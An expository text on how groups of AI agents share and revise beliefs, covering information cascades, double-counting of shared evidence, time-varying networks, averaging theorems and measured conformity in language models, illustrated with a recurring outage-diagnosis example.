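An agent can also go wrong by treating opinions as independent when they share a source. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models agents who act in turn and assume that everyone before them relied only on private information. These agents report exact credences, so their errors don't come from the coarse answers that cause cascades.

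Suppose the first two logs in the outage point to the release, which is wrong, and the other four point to the certificate. The table shows the odds each agent gives the release if it multiplies together the odds from its own log and from every opinion it reads:

| Agent | Own log points to | Odds if it reads everyone before it | Odds if it reads only the agent before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | release | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
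| B | release | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| C | certificate | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| D | certificate | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| E | certificate | 256 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| F | certificate | 65,536 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The right-hand column shows what an agent with access to all the logs so far would conclude. In the other column, C counts A's log twice, once from A directly and once through B's opinion. F counts A's log 16 times and B's 8 times, because each log is counted once for every path by which it reaches the reader. When each agent reads only the one before it, each log has just one path, and the same naive reasoning gives the correct answer.

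If the agents shared only their verdicts, the same six logs would also produce a wrong cascade. But a careful agent in F's place would put the odds at only 2 to 1, and one or two more logs could change its mind. The naive F is almost certain, so a few more logs would not change its mind.

Dasaratha and He tested this prediction with people who guessed in sequences of 40. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. In the sparse networks, the last eight people were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no guesses, compared with 5.7% more often in the dense networks. Fully rational agents would not have shown such a gap. The comparison covers 130 networks of each kind. Averaged over all 40 people, density made no significant difference, because those who guessed early did better in the dense networks. Sparse links helped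 only after a long chain of guesses, and most groups of AI agents have far fewer than 40 members.

### When people see choices, evidence or both

A rational agent that already has the evidence gains nothing from seeing choices that only repeat it, and a naive agent may do worse after seeing them. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested this with 606 people. In each game, participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The split was six to four, so a single draw matched the majority colour 60% of the time. In each of 20 rounds, participants made a guess and then saw a new draw of their own. Some saw only their own draws, while others also saw their group's earlier guesses, its earlier draws, or both.

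In groups of eight, people who saw both guesses and draws were right about 5% more often than people who saw only draws, and they agreed with one another more. The guesses added no evidence, but people sometimes misread the draws, and imitating others helped correct those errors. When the draws were nearly balanced, people who saw only draws picked the better-supported colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw guesses. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, people mostly ignored the guesses.

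One weakness is that everyone who saw only draws took part online, while half of the sessions with both kinds of information took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory sessions with both kinds, so the setting is unlikely to explain the result.

People who saw one another's guesses but not one another's draws did better than people who saw only their own draws, and worse than people who saw everyone's draws. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when members shared only guesses, but about 10% better when they shared both draws and guesses. This fits the cascade model, in which extra members add little if their evidence stays private, although here the same people guessed repeatedly and kept receiving new evidence.

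People can give others' choices too little weight or too much, depending on the setting. Agranov and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people chose in turn, which found that participants followed their own information more often than was good for them. They also cite an experiment in which four people moved at a time and would have done better to ignore earlier choices.

### A herding theorem for language-model agents

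*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that a sequence of language-model agents will enter an information cascade with probability 1 after a finite number of turns. From then on, they all choose the same action.

Each agent in the proof has two parts. A language model reads a private text, such as a user's posts, and reduces it to a simple reading, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A separate program, the Bayesian engine, combines this reading with the earlier agents' choices and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The agents act in a fixed order, and every later agent sees each choice but not the reading behind it. The theorem also holds if each agent passes its reading to a limited number of later agents and those agents ignore the choice based on it, so this sharing can delay a cascade but not prevent it.

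The theorem is older than language models. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) states it for Bayesian agents in general and describes it as well known in economics. Jain and Krishnamurthy add a demonstration with Mixtral-8x7B, whose readings were right 80% of the time. They show two runs with different starting beliefs. Both ended in cascades, one of them on the wrong answer, but two runs are too few to estimate how often that happens.

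The theorem does not show how a language model reacts to other agents' verdicts, because the Bayesian engine does all the updating. An ordinary AI agent has no such engine, so it may give the verdicts in its prompt more or less weight than Bayes' rule would. Only measurements on off-the-shelf models, such as those by Hashemi and colleagues, can show whether it gives them too much or too little. The theorem also does not cover agents that answer repeatedly while the set of agents they read changes.

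Jain and Krishnamurthy describe another problem, which they call data incest. When agents share beliefs in no fixed order, an agent may receive a belief that already includes its own earlier evidence and count that evidence again. This could happen in the first version of the outage. E learns of the expired certificate from F in round 3, and F reads E's answer in round 4. If E writes only that the certificate is to blame, F may take this as independent support for its own finding.

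### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

An AI agent's message can contain a verdict, a credence, an argument, a quoted log line or all of these. Which model applies depends on what the agents write. If they take turns and pass on only verdicts, the cascade model applies. If they quote their logs in full, later agents can pool the evidence. If they also use what they have read to decide what to investigate next, the Bala-Goyal model is closer.

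A cascade cannot start in round 1 if all agents answer alone, as in the procedure that Fan and colleagues describe. The first six verdicts all reflect private evidence, so an agent that counts them in round 2 counts each log once. From round 3 on, the verdicts an agent reads may already depend on one another, so it can count the same log several times.

Reasons are harder to classify as conclusions or evidence. "The release changed the database settings" is useful evidence to an agent that can inspect the release, but an agent that has only the message must take it on trust. The sender may also be repeating another agent's claim. A quoted log line with its time stamp is safer, because an agent that receives it from two neighbours can see that both sent the same line. If both neighbours write only that the certificate looks suspicious, the agent cannot tell whether they reached that view independently.

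Li and colleagues found that agents who can send evidence do not necessarily send it. Readers who receive evidence can still be swayed by the verdicts that come with it. In the urn experiment, people who could see every draw still relied on one another's guesses when the draws were nearly evenly split.

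## What happens to learning when an agent's neighbours change?

In the models so far, each agent reads the same neighbours throughout the task. If evidence can travel from one agent to another, it can start being passed on in any round. When links open and close during the task, whether evidence reaches an agent also depends on the order in which the links open.

### The same links in a different order

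Suppose agent A holds a piece of evidence that agents B and C lack. C can learn it from B if B meets A before meeting C, but not if B meets C first. A record that lists only who met whom would be the same in both cases.

The first order contains a time-respecting path from A to C, and the second does not. Holme and Saramäki (2011), in *Temporal Networks*, require only that the times of the contacts on such a path never decrease. The rule is slightly stricter for AI agents that work in rounds. Each agent reads answers from the previous round, so each contact on the path must happen in a later round than the one before it.

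In a fixed network, a path from A to B and a path from B to C always form a path from A to C, but time-respecting paths combine this way only if the first ends before the second begins. Evidence can also flow one way even when every contact is mutual. If A meets B and B then meets C, C can learn what A knows, but A never learns what C knows. Because paths also expire, Holme and Saramäki speak of a path only within a stated period. They call everyone whose information can reach an agent in that period the agent's source set.

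Suppose each agent in the outage passes on everything it has read. A and D have the largest source sets, each containing four of the five other agents. Neither set includes F, which has the log entry. Among the six agents, only 17 of the 30 possible sender-receiver pairs have a time-respecting path from sender to receiver.

The outage used three sets of links, one each for rounds 2, 3 and 4. The table shows what happens if the system uses the same three sets in a different order:

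| Order of the three sets | Agents with the log entry at the end |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (the original) | C, E, F |
| 2, 4, 3 | E, F |
| 3, 2, 4 | C, D, E, F |
| 3, 4, 2 | B, C, D, E, F |
| 4, 2, 3 | C, D, E, F |
| 4, 3, 2 | D, E, F |

The same links can lead to different votes depending on the order in which they occur. If every agent with the entry blames the certificate and the rest blame the release, the group votes four to two for the wrong cause in one order and five to one for the right cause in another.

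These figures depend on agents continuing to repeat what they know. If F had mentioned its log only in its first answer, nobody would have received the entry, because no agent reads F in round 2. Holme and Saramäki describe the same effect in records of mobile phone calls, where information could reach a large part of the network only if people were still passing it on about two days after hearing it.

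### Learning on a network of students

Time-respecting paths show which evidence can reach an agent, but not how the agent uses it. To study both, Michalski and colleagues ran Zollman's model of the two treatments on a network that changes from day to day.

The contacts came from the phones of about 180 students, which had logged calls and text messages. A contact gives the link between two students a weight of 0.3, which then decays exponentially, and the link disappears when its weight drops below 0.2. A single text message keeps a link open for three days. The simulation covers 110 days of one semester and leaves out the holidays, when much of the network vanishes. On average, 148 students had at least one link, and there were 157 links between them. Joining 148 people into one connected network takes at least 147 links, so the network had only about 10 more than the minimum.

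As in Zollman's simulations, each student starts with a random credence between 0 and 1. Students with a credence above 0.5 try the new option ten times per iteration, unless they have no links, in which case they run no trials. The group reaches a correct consensus when all students with links are above 0.99, and a wrong one when they are all at 0.5 or below. The group can therefore be in "consensus" while a student without links believes the opposite.

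For comparison, Michalski and colleagues ran the model on fixed networks with 148 agents. These included the complete network, the ring, a random network, a "small-world" network with some long-distance links, and a network in which a few agents have many links. They also ran it on the students' network, fixed as it stood on day 15.

The simulations tested nine success rates for the new option, from 0.5001 to 0.55, against 0.5 for the old one. Each rate had 1,000 runs of up to about 10,000 iterations, with 91 iterations per simulated day. On the easier problems, every run on the changing network ended in a correct consensus. On harder ones, the changing network reached one less often than most of the fixed networks did. At a success rate of 0.505, its largest component reached a correct consensus more often than the whole network did, and average credence was about the same as on the fixed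 networks. Most students had learned the truth by the end of these runs, and those who hadn't were in small groups at the edge of the network.

The changing network was also the slowest at every level of difficulty. Even on the easiest problem, which the fixed networks solved very quickly, it needed nearly 1,500 iterations, or a little over 16 days at 91 iterations a day. The trials cannot have taken that long on such an easy problem, so most of the time was probably spent waiting for cut-off students to meet someone who was still testing.

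In this model, small components can easily end up with nobody testing the new option. Each student has an even chance of starting at 0.5 or below, so in an isolated pair there is a one in four chance that neither ever tries it. For a component of ten, the chance is below one in a thousand. Some pairs that do begin testing stop after bad luck in their first trials. In a fixed network, an isolated pair that isn't testing will never start or resume, which kept the fixed random and small-world networks from reaching full consensus in some runs. In the changing network, a new link could get the pair testing by bringing it results from someone who was still testing.

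The frozen copy of the students' network was very unlikely to reach an overall consensus, because its components could never exchange results. The changing network, helped by new links, had a high chance of reaching one. Change therefore looks harmful compared with a ring, which is always connected, but helpful compared with a fixed network that is already disconnected. Much of the delay that Michalski and colleagues measured comes from the network being disconnected, so a system whose graph changes but stays connected in every round might avoid that part of the delay.

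In a second experiment, the students updated once a day for 110 days on a fairly easy problem. Average credence rose steadily on the fixed networks but went up and down on the changing one as students dropped out and came back. They often returned with a low credence they had picked up from a small group that had given up on the new option. When the students updated only every three, five or ten days, the group learned more slowly but in the same direction.

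Michalski and colleagues expect that the longer two components hold different views, the harder it will be to bring them together, but their own model gives little reason to think so. Once nobody in a component tests the new option, credences there stop changing, so a long separation has the same effect as a short one. When the components reconnect, agents in the stuck component have no results to share and can only receive them. AI agents also exchange verdicts and arguments, so agents in a component that is wrong could persuade those in one that is right, and might grow more certain by repeating the same verdict to one another. The student simulation cannot show how often that would happen.

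The paper never formally defines the "uninformed agents" mentioned in its abstract. It reports consensus, average credence and the number of students using each option, so it cannot show how many students ended up without evidence that others had. It also studies only one part of one dataset, and Michalski and colleagues say that larger studies need to confirm the findings. The students' contacts were recorded before the simulation began, so nobody in it gained or lost a neighbour because of what they believed. In some AI systems, the agents or a routing program choose the links, so beliefs can affect which agents are connected.

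### When repeated averaging leads to agreement

Engineers have studied changing networks for longer than philosophers have, because sensors and vehicles often lose contact with one another. Engineers mostly use DeGroot's averaging rule, with weights that can change from round to round.

*Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, by Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, gives conditions under which agents that repeatedly take weighted averages of opinions converge on a single value. Every agent must give at least some fixed minimum weight to its own opinion and to each opinion it reads. There must also be a fixed number of rounds such that the links from each successive block of that length, taken together, connect every agent to every other in both directions, either directly or through other agents. The network may be disconnected in every individual round. For example, if agents A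 and B exchange opinions in odd rounds and B and C do so in even rounds, a block of two rounds is enough to connect all three.

Agents can fail to agree if their links keep recurring but the wait between recurrences has no limit. Suppose A has a credence of 0.1, C has 0.9, and B moves between them. B reads A repeatedly until its credence almost matches A's, and only then does A read B. B then does the same with C. If B stays longer on each visit, A and C get back little more than what they already think. Their credences can stay far apart forever, even though each agent influences the other infinitely often. This example depends on B reading A while A is not reading B. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis note that when all exchanges go both ways, agreement no longer requires a limit on the wait.

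The value that the agents agree on depends on the order of the links as well as on their first opinions. Suppose A starts with a credence of 0.8 that the release is to blame, and F starts with 0.2. They take turns reading each other's current credence, and each reader moves to the midpoint between the two. If A reads first, it moves to 0.5, then F moves to 0.35, then A to 0.425, and they eventually converge on 0.4. If F reads first, they converge on 0.6. They end up in full agreement either way, but the order changes which cause they blame. The first reader's initial opinion gets only a third of the weight in the final value, so the effective sample size is 1.8 rather than 2.

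Agreement can also take a very long time. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show that with one-way links on a changing graph, the worst-case time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For two-way links, they give an averaging method whose time grows at most with the cube of that number. *A lower bound for distributed averaging algorithms* (2010) notes that rounds without links can delay agreement for arbitrarily long, which is another reason to limit the wait. It also proves that more elaborate local averaging rules cannot improve on the worst case.

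### Agents who start without an opinion

*Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the 2016 draft mentioned earlier, describes how opinions spread to agents who start without one. Such an agent ignores neighbours who also have no opinion. It adopts in full the first opinion that reaches it, and from then on it averages like everyone else. An opinion that arrives early therefore gains supporters who have no evidence of their own, and each of them counts in later averaging.

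In one example, 300 agents stand in a ring, and eight of them, in two small clusters, each receive a signal of 0 or 1. Three of the eight signals are ones, so a fair average would be 0.375. The group instead settles near 0.75 when the clusters are far apart and near 0.97 when they are close together. This happens because the signals at the outer edges of the clusters, most of which happen to be ones, spread to the surrounding agents, while the signals in between have almost no influence.

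Banerjee and colleagues also construct a network in which a single signal ends up with nearly all the weight, though no agent has more than three neighbours. The network is a branching tree inside a very large ring. The signal that starts nearest to one of the tree's connections to the ring enters the tree first, then spreads through it to almost the whole ring before the others have travelled far. If every agent had started with its own signal, this network would have met Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd.

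Real networks seem to do better than that. In simulations on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, the final opinion was as reliable as an equal average of 22.4% fewer signals than the villagers had received. This gap between the effective sample size and the number of signals rose to 34.4% when 20 signals all started in three neighbourhoods.

The networks in these examples are fixed, but if links changed during the task, their timing would matter in the same way, because it determines which opinion an agent reads first. Suppose A has a credence of 0.9 in the release, F has 0.1, and the other four agents have no opinion. If those four read A in the first round and everyone reads everyone in the second, the group settles on 0.77, compared with 0.23 if the four read F first.

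AI agents usually each answer alone before reading one another's answers, which protects them from the problem. A system loses this protection if it adds agents partway through or lets an agent read others' answers before giving its first.

### Why agreement is not truth

If the agents' first opinions share an error, averaging keeps it, even if the network changes in the best possible way. Agents need to keep receiving new evidence to reach the truth rather than just agree.

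Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2014), in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Cooperative Learning Over Time-Varying Directed Graphs*, prove that a group can learn even when its communication links are one-way and change in ways nobody knows in advance. Some of the agents repeatedly receive private signals. Each agent updates on its own signals by Bayes' rule and combines its beliefs with those of its current neighbours. If the links that appear during each period of bounded length together connect everyone, all agents come to believe the hypotheses that best explain the whole group's signals. The remaining error shrinks geometrically, by a roughly constant factor per round. The agents can only choose among the hypotheses they consider, so a group that considers the release and a cyberattack but never an expired certificate will settle on one of the first two.

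Wang and Chazelle (2016), in *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network*, get a similar result for agents who remember only their current belief. The truth is a number, and each agent has an estimate of it and a measure of how precise it thinks the estimate is. In each round, each agent draws a random value from its belief, adds noise and sends the result to the agents reading it. A reader averages the values it receives with its own estimate, giving its estimate more weight the more signals it already includes. Some links lead to a source that sends the true number plus noise.

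If every agent reads that source at least once in every fixed number of rounds, all estimates converge on the truth with probability 1. Wang and Chazelle show that reading it infinitely often is not enough, using an example of two agents who both start with an estimate of 2 when the truth is 0. The first agent reads the source once, which lowers its expected estimate to 1. It then reads the second agent, whose estimate is still 2, and two such signals raise its expected estimate to 1.5. Next, the second agent reads the source and then reads only the first agent until its own expected estimate has risen again. They keep taking turns, with longer and longer gaps between readings of the source. Both agents read the source infinitely often, but their expected estimates never settle below 1.

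Reading more neighbours can slow learning, because their signals compete with those from the source. If agents read the source once every 1/γ rounds and read at most d others at a time, Wang and Chazelle prove that the expected error shrinks at least about as fast as t^(−γ/d), where t is the number of rounds. If an agent reads the source every fifth round and never reads more than three agents at once, γ/d is 1/15, so halving the error bound takes about 33,000 times as many rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and a typical group may learn much faster, but the bound is too weak to be useful over the length of a real task.

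Agents may also keep the same neighbours and change how much they trust them. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that such a group can still learn the truth if its members keep receiving signals that together are enough to identify it. They also show that the information members receive limits how fast the group can learn, whatever rule it uses to combine opinions. Under some rules, a single agent with no useful information of its own can slow the whole group down.

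### What the theorems promise for a few rounds

If the three rounds of links in the outage repeated forever, they would meet the condition on links, because together they connect every agent to every other in both directions. In a second pass, B and D would have received the log entry in round 5 and A in round 6. But the task ended after round 4, with all three still uninformed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe where a group ends up if it never stops. Most groups of AI agents stop after a handful of rounds.

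A developer who wants everyone to have the evidence by round 4 needs a stronger condition, which is a time-respecting path from every agent to every other agent within those four rounds. This may be impossible if agents can only talk in pairs, because the number of agents that have a piece of evidence can then at most double each round. Six agents therefore need at least three rounds, and twenty need at least five.

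Short tasks usually lack the continuing evidence too. In the procedure Fan and colleagues describe, agents get no new information about the world after round 1. This fits the averaging theorem, which guarantees agreement, better than the theorems about truth. Agents that can run searches or open further logs between rounds are closer to the conditions of the theorems about truth, provided they do so regularly and don't just look for support for what they already believe.

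It is also uncertain whether AI agents give every message they read the minimum weight that the averaging theorem requires. If an agent ignores a neighbour's messages, the link from that neighbour does not count towards connecting the group.

### When the truth itself changes

So far the right answer has stayed the same while the network changed. In some tasks the answer changes as well, for example when engineers repair one fault and another appears. A group that has agreed on the right answer can then be slow to notice that it is no longer right.

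Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, model agents who choose between two actions. At random moments, a new coin toss determines which action is better. Agents always see their neighbours' actions and payoffs through strong links. Weak links open only occasionally, letting two agents who are taking different actions see each other's action and payoff once before the link closes for a while. The agents reason by Bayes' rule but take whichever action looks best now, and never experiment. Very rarely, an agent takes the other action by mistake.

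In a network with only strong links, agents do hardly better than if they chose at random. As long as they do not care too much about matching their neighbours, the long-run share of agents taking the better action is at most

1/2 + ε / (2 × (λ + ε))

where λ is how often the coin toss happens and ε is how often someone in the group makes a mistake. If mistakes are a hundred times rarer than coin tosses, the share is at most 50.5%. The agents in a connected group all learn which action is better and all take it. After the next change, nobody is taking the other action, so nobody can see that it now pays more. Only a mistake can reveal this.

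Occasional links can fix the problem, but only if part of the group stays separate most of the time. In the best network that Acemoglu and colleagues find, most agents form one strongly linked centre, and each of the remaining agents has a single weak link to it. Some outer agents will be taking the action that the centre has given up. When that action becomes the better one, an agent in the centre soon sees this through a weak link, and the whole centre switches. With enough agents, and under certain conditions on how often the links open, the share taking the better action approaches 100%.

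Replacing a strong link with a weak one does not help by itself. Two agents joined only by a weak link do worse than two joined by a strong one, because information travels more slowly and there is no large group to benefit from the variety. The model also makes weak links very effective, because they open only between agents who are acting differently, and one observation shows which action is better. By contrast, an AI agent that receives an occasional message from outside its group may have to weigh that one unfamiliar conclusion against many from within the group.

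Agents who keep receiving signals of their own can follow a changing truth even on a fixed network, but they have to separate new information from old. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) gives the example of a reader who follows many news outlets. Each outlet reports a mixture of its own fresh but noisy information and an exact figure from the day before. If all outlets mix the two in the same proportions, the reader cannot separate them, however many outlets there are.

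Suppose half of the outlets have better sources and give fresh information a weight of 0.8, while the others give it 0.4. If the older figure was 5 and the newer one is 10, the first half report 9 on average and the second half 7. A reader who knows the weights can take one and a half times the first average, subtract half of the second, and get exactly 10. The reader has to subtract the second group's reports because they help show how much old information is in the first group's. Naive readers, who treat all reports as independent and average them, get 8.

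Groups of AI agents that answer in rounds have the same problem, because every message they read is at least one round old. This is true of C's answer when A reads it in round 4 of the outage.

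## How does one AI agent change its answer after reading others?

In each round of a group discussion, each agent reads messages and answers again. The models described so far use an assumed rule for how an agent revises its answer. Researchers can measure how AI agents revise theirs, because they can put the same AI model in the same position thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

The two main candidate rules, DeGroot averaging and Bayes' rule, can move an agent's credence in opposite directions. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that the release caused the outage, and reads that another agent's credence is 0.6. DeGroot averaging with equal weights lowers the first agent's credence to 0.75. But if both agents started from even odds and have independent evidence, the second agent's evidence favours the release as the cause by 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule then raises the first agent's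 odds from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, which is a credence of 0.93.

### Measuring a single revision

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their estimates after reading another participant's. Each test was a short chat about a claim, such as that bats are blind. The chat history showed the model already putting the claim's probability at, say, 20%. The next message reported another participant's estimate, say 80%, and asked the model for an updated two-digit percentage.

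A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and normally draws one at random. Instead of using a single draw, Dhayalkar averaged all the numbers from 00 to 99, weighting each by the model's probability of writing it. If a model has a 60% chance of writing 70 and a 40% chance of writing 80, its credence is about 0.74. This removes the randomness of the draw, so repeated measurements agree to within 0.005.

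The realized weight is the change in the agent's credence divided by the distance to the peer's:

realized weight = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence)

An agent's realized weight is how far it moves toward a peer's credence, as a fraction of the gap between them. An agent that moves from 0.20 to 0.50 after reading 0.80 has a realized weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the agent ignores the peer and 1 if it copies the peer. Dhayalkar tested combinations of seven starting credences, seven peer credences, four wordings and 45 claims, for a total of 73,080 exchanges, including control runs that only asked the model to reconsider.

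All three assumptions behind averaging failed in these exchanges. One is that the new credence lies between the two old ones, but depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range. Part of this was unrelated to the peer, because the models also changed their credence in the control runs. Counting only updates that went against this drift leaves 4% to 38%.

Averaging with equal weights also keeps the mean of two agents' answers the same when they read each other. In the tests, that mean shifted by 0.07 to 0.25 on average. Averaging gives a peer's number the same weight however the peer phrases it, but for most models the weight depended on the wording. Dhayalkar attributes this to how certain the peer sounded rather than the length of the message.

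Some agents moved away from the peer's credence after reading it. Suppose an agent at 0.60 reads a peer's 0.90 and drops to 0.54. Its realized weight is its change divided by the initial gap, or −0.06/0.30 = −0.2, which no averaging rule can produce. Among exchanges where the two credences differed by at least 0.30, between 5% and 24% had a negative weight.

A negative weight, which Dhayalkar treats as repulsion, can also result from good reasoning. The Bayesian agent that goes from 0.9 to 0.93 after reading 0.6 has a weight of −0.1. Other negative weights may come from the drift seen in the control runs, since the count of negative weights does not subtract it. These updates rule out averaging, but they do not show that the agents were reacting against their peers.

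### How a small drift grows

A drift too small to notice in one exchange can determine a group's final opinion. Suppose each round raises a group's average credence in a false claim by 0.03. A group that starts at 0.30 passes 0.89 after 20 rounds, and one that starts at 0.70 passes it after seven, so the starting opinions affect only how long this takes.

To test this on a large scale, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured revisions into a formula and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In every round, each agent read one contact drawn at random, so who read whom kept changing. The table compares the average drift in single exchanges with the result of the simulations:

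| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Did most simulated groups end up believing the false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | yes, in 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | yes, in 88% of runs |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | no |
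| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | no |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | no |

The two smallest models drifted upwards by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, so their groups were just agreeing with whatever claim they were given. Qwen2.5-3B rejected the false claims, but mostly because it drifted downwards in general. Its real groups also ended below 0.5 on a true claim.

In the simulations, credence in false claims rose in the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B groups, although both models' average drift on false claims was slightly negative. The two results can differ because the average gives equal weight to 15 false claims and to every combination of credences. The simulations used only two of those claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains, and a group passes through only some of the combinations.

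Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. On the false claims, the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B groups finished at average credences of 0.73 and 0.79, so Dhayalkar's term "confident" belief fits the smallest models better than these two. Averaging predicted single steps reasonably well but final credences poorly. In one case with Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that credence in a false claim would rise, but the real group's credence fell.

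The graph's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the simulated groups' final average. This result alone does not contradict averaging theory, which mainly uses connectivity to predict how quickly a group agrees. Peers' wording mattered much more. With everything else unchanged, groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at 0.30 on average when peers sounded certain and at 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

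These are small models, and they answered with only a number, without reasoning first. The messages they read contained another participant's estimate but no new evidence. The models' answers drifted even without a message, so agents that never read one another might end up with some of the same false beliefs if asked to reconsider enough times. Repeating the control for 30 rounds would show how much of the result comes from social influence.

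### Advice of known accuracy

Dhayalkar's messages left out how reliable the other participant was, so the tests had no single correct revision. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) included this information in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave the model Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. The researchers invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely.

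With this information, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. If an agent is 80% confident and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the agent's odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Its credence is then 0.63, and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an agent should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
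|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-choice question provides no information, yet its advice often changed Gemma's answer. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

In those trials, the model could not see its own first answer. When it could, it switched after contrary advice in 39% of cases instead of 85%. On an easy task, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not blindly copying itself. GPT-4o showed the same two biases. A developer who includes an agent's last answer in its next prompt probably makes the agent less likely to change that answer when others disagree.

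### Private evidence against other agents' choices

An adviser whose accuracy is known is much like an earlier agent in the cascade model. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports a cascade-style test on nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three equally accurate advisers. The paper estimates how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 means the source shifted the odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

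| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Weight on the private clue | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical diagnosis | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The models gave too little weight to all the information in the medical and investment cases. In the legal case, where all the information was weak, they gave too much weight to the advisers. Whether an adviser was human or AI made no difference.

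This caution does not prevent a cascade. The clues in the medical case are as accurate as the logs in the earlier cascade example, so the medical weights can be applied to that example. If A and B both say "release" and C's log points to the certificate, the two verdicts have a combined weight of 1.32, while the log has a weight of 0.57. C still says "release", but with less confidence than a Bayesian agent would have. With the weights from the legal case, a single verdict outweighs an agent's own evidence, so B would tend to follow A and the cascade could start with the first choice. When the evidence in the legal case was evenly balanced, the models sided with their private clue in only 40% of trials.

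The legal result is less extreme than a weight of 1.55 suggests. When the correct probability was 0.65, the models' average confidence was 0.68, and they nearly always chose the more likely option. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one scenario, so the topic may explain some of the difference. The prompts described each adviser's accuracy in the absence of other information, so the test does not show whether a model would notice that later advisers had copied earlier ones.

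In another test, AI agents relied on their own evidence more than people did. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, took an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals and repeated it with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Each trader saw a private signal about an asset and the history of earlier trades. The AI agents followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up at most 9% of AI decisions and about 20% of human ones.

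Hansen and Lee call following the private signal "rational", but it isn't always the best choice, and their AI agents sometimes did worse by ignoring the information in earlier trades. Extra instructions on maximizing profit made the agents join cascades when that was profitable, though still reluctantly. This reluctance may help a group for the same reason that a slightly overconfident agent does in the cascade model. The agents did not consistently follow their signals or make the best choice. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, very few decisions followed the signal, although the labels contained the same information.

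Agents in a cascade also have to infer the evidence behind a choice. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in prediction markets, where three AI traders with private clues traded a contract that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes. Together their clues settled the question, so traders who drew the right conclusions from price movements would push the price to the correct value. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. This fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5, no better than guessing, in the hardest, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what others knew.

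The agents in those markets ran on smaller or older models. Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often stayed near 0.5. An agent can therefore be good at interpreting one peer's choice and still fail to interpret a long chain of choices.

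### Confidence in oneself and in peers

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied which answers an agent adopts. They gave multiple-choice questions, mostly to GPT-4o-mini, and compared the model's answers before and after it read a peer's. They count any change of answer as herd behaviour, so their figures include changes that a good reasoner would also make.

Cho and colleagues found that agents switched most when they had little confidence in their own answer and much in the peer's. If the peer gave the answer that the agent considered second most likely, the agent switched 48% of the time on average, compared with 29% if the peer gave the least likely answer. The study measures "perceived confidence" in a peer by the probability the agent had assigned to the peer's answer, so the result mostly shows that agents move to answers they already found plausible. A Bayesian agent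 would do the same, because reversing a slight preference takes less evidence than reversing a strong one.

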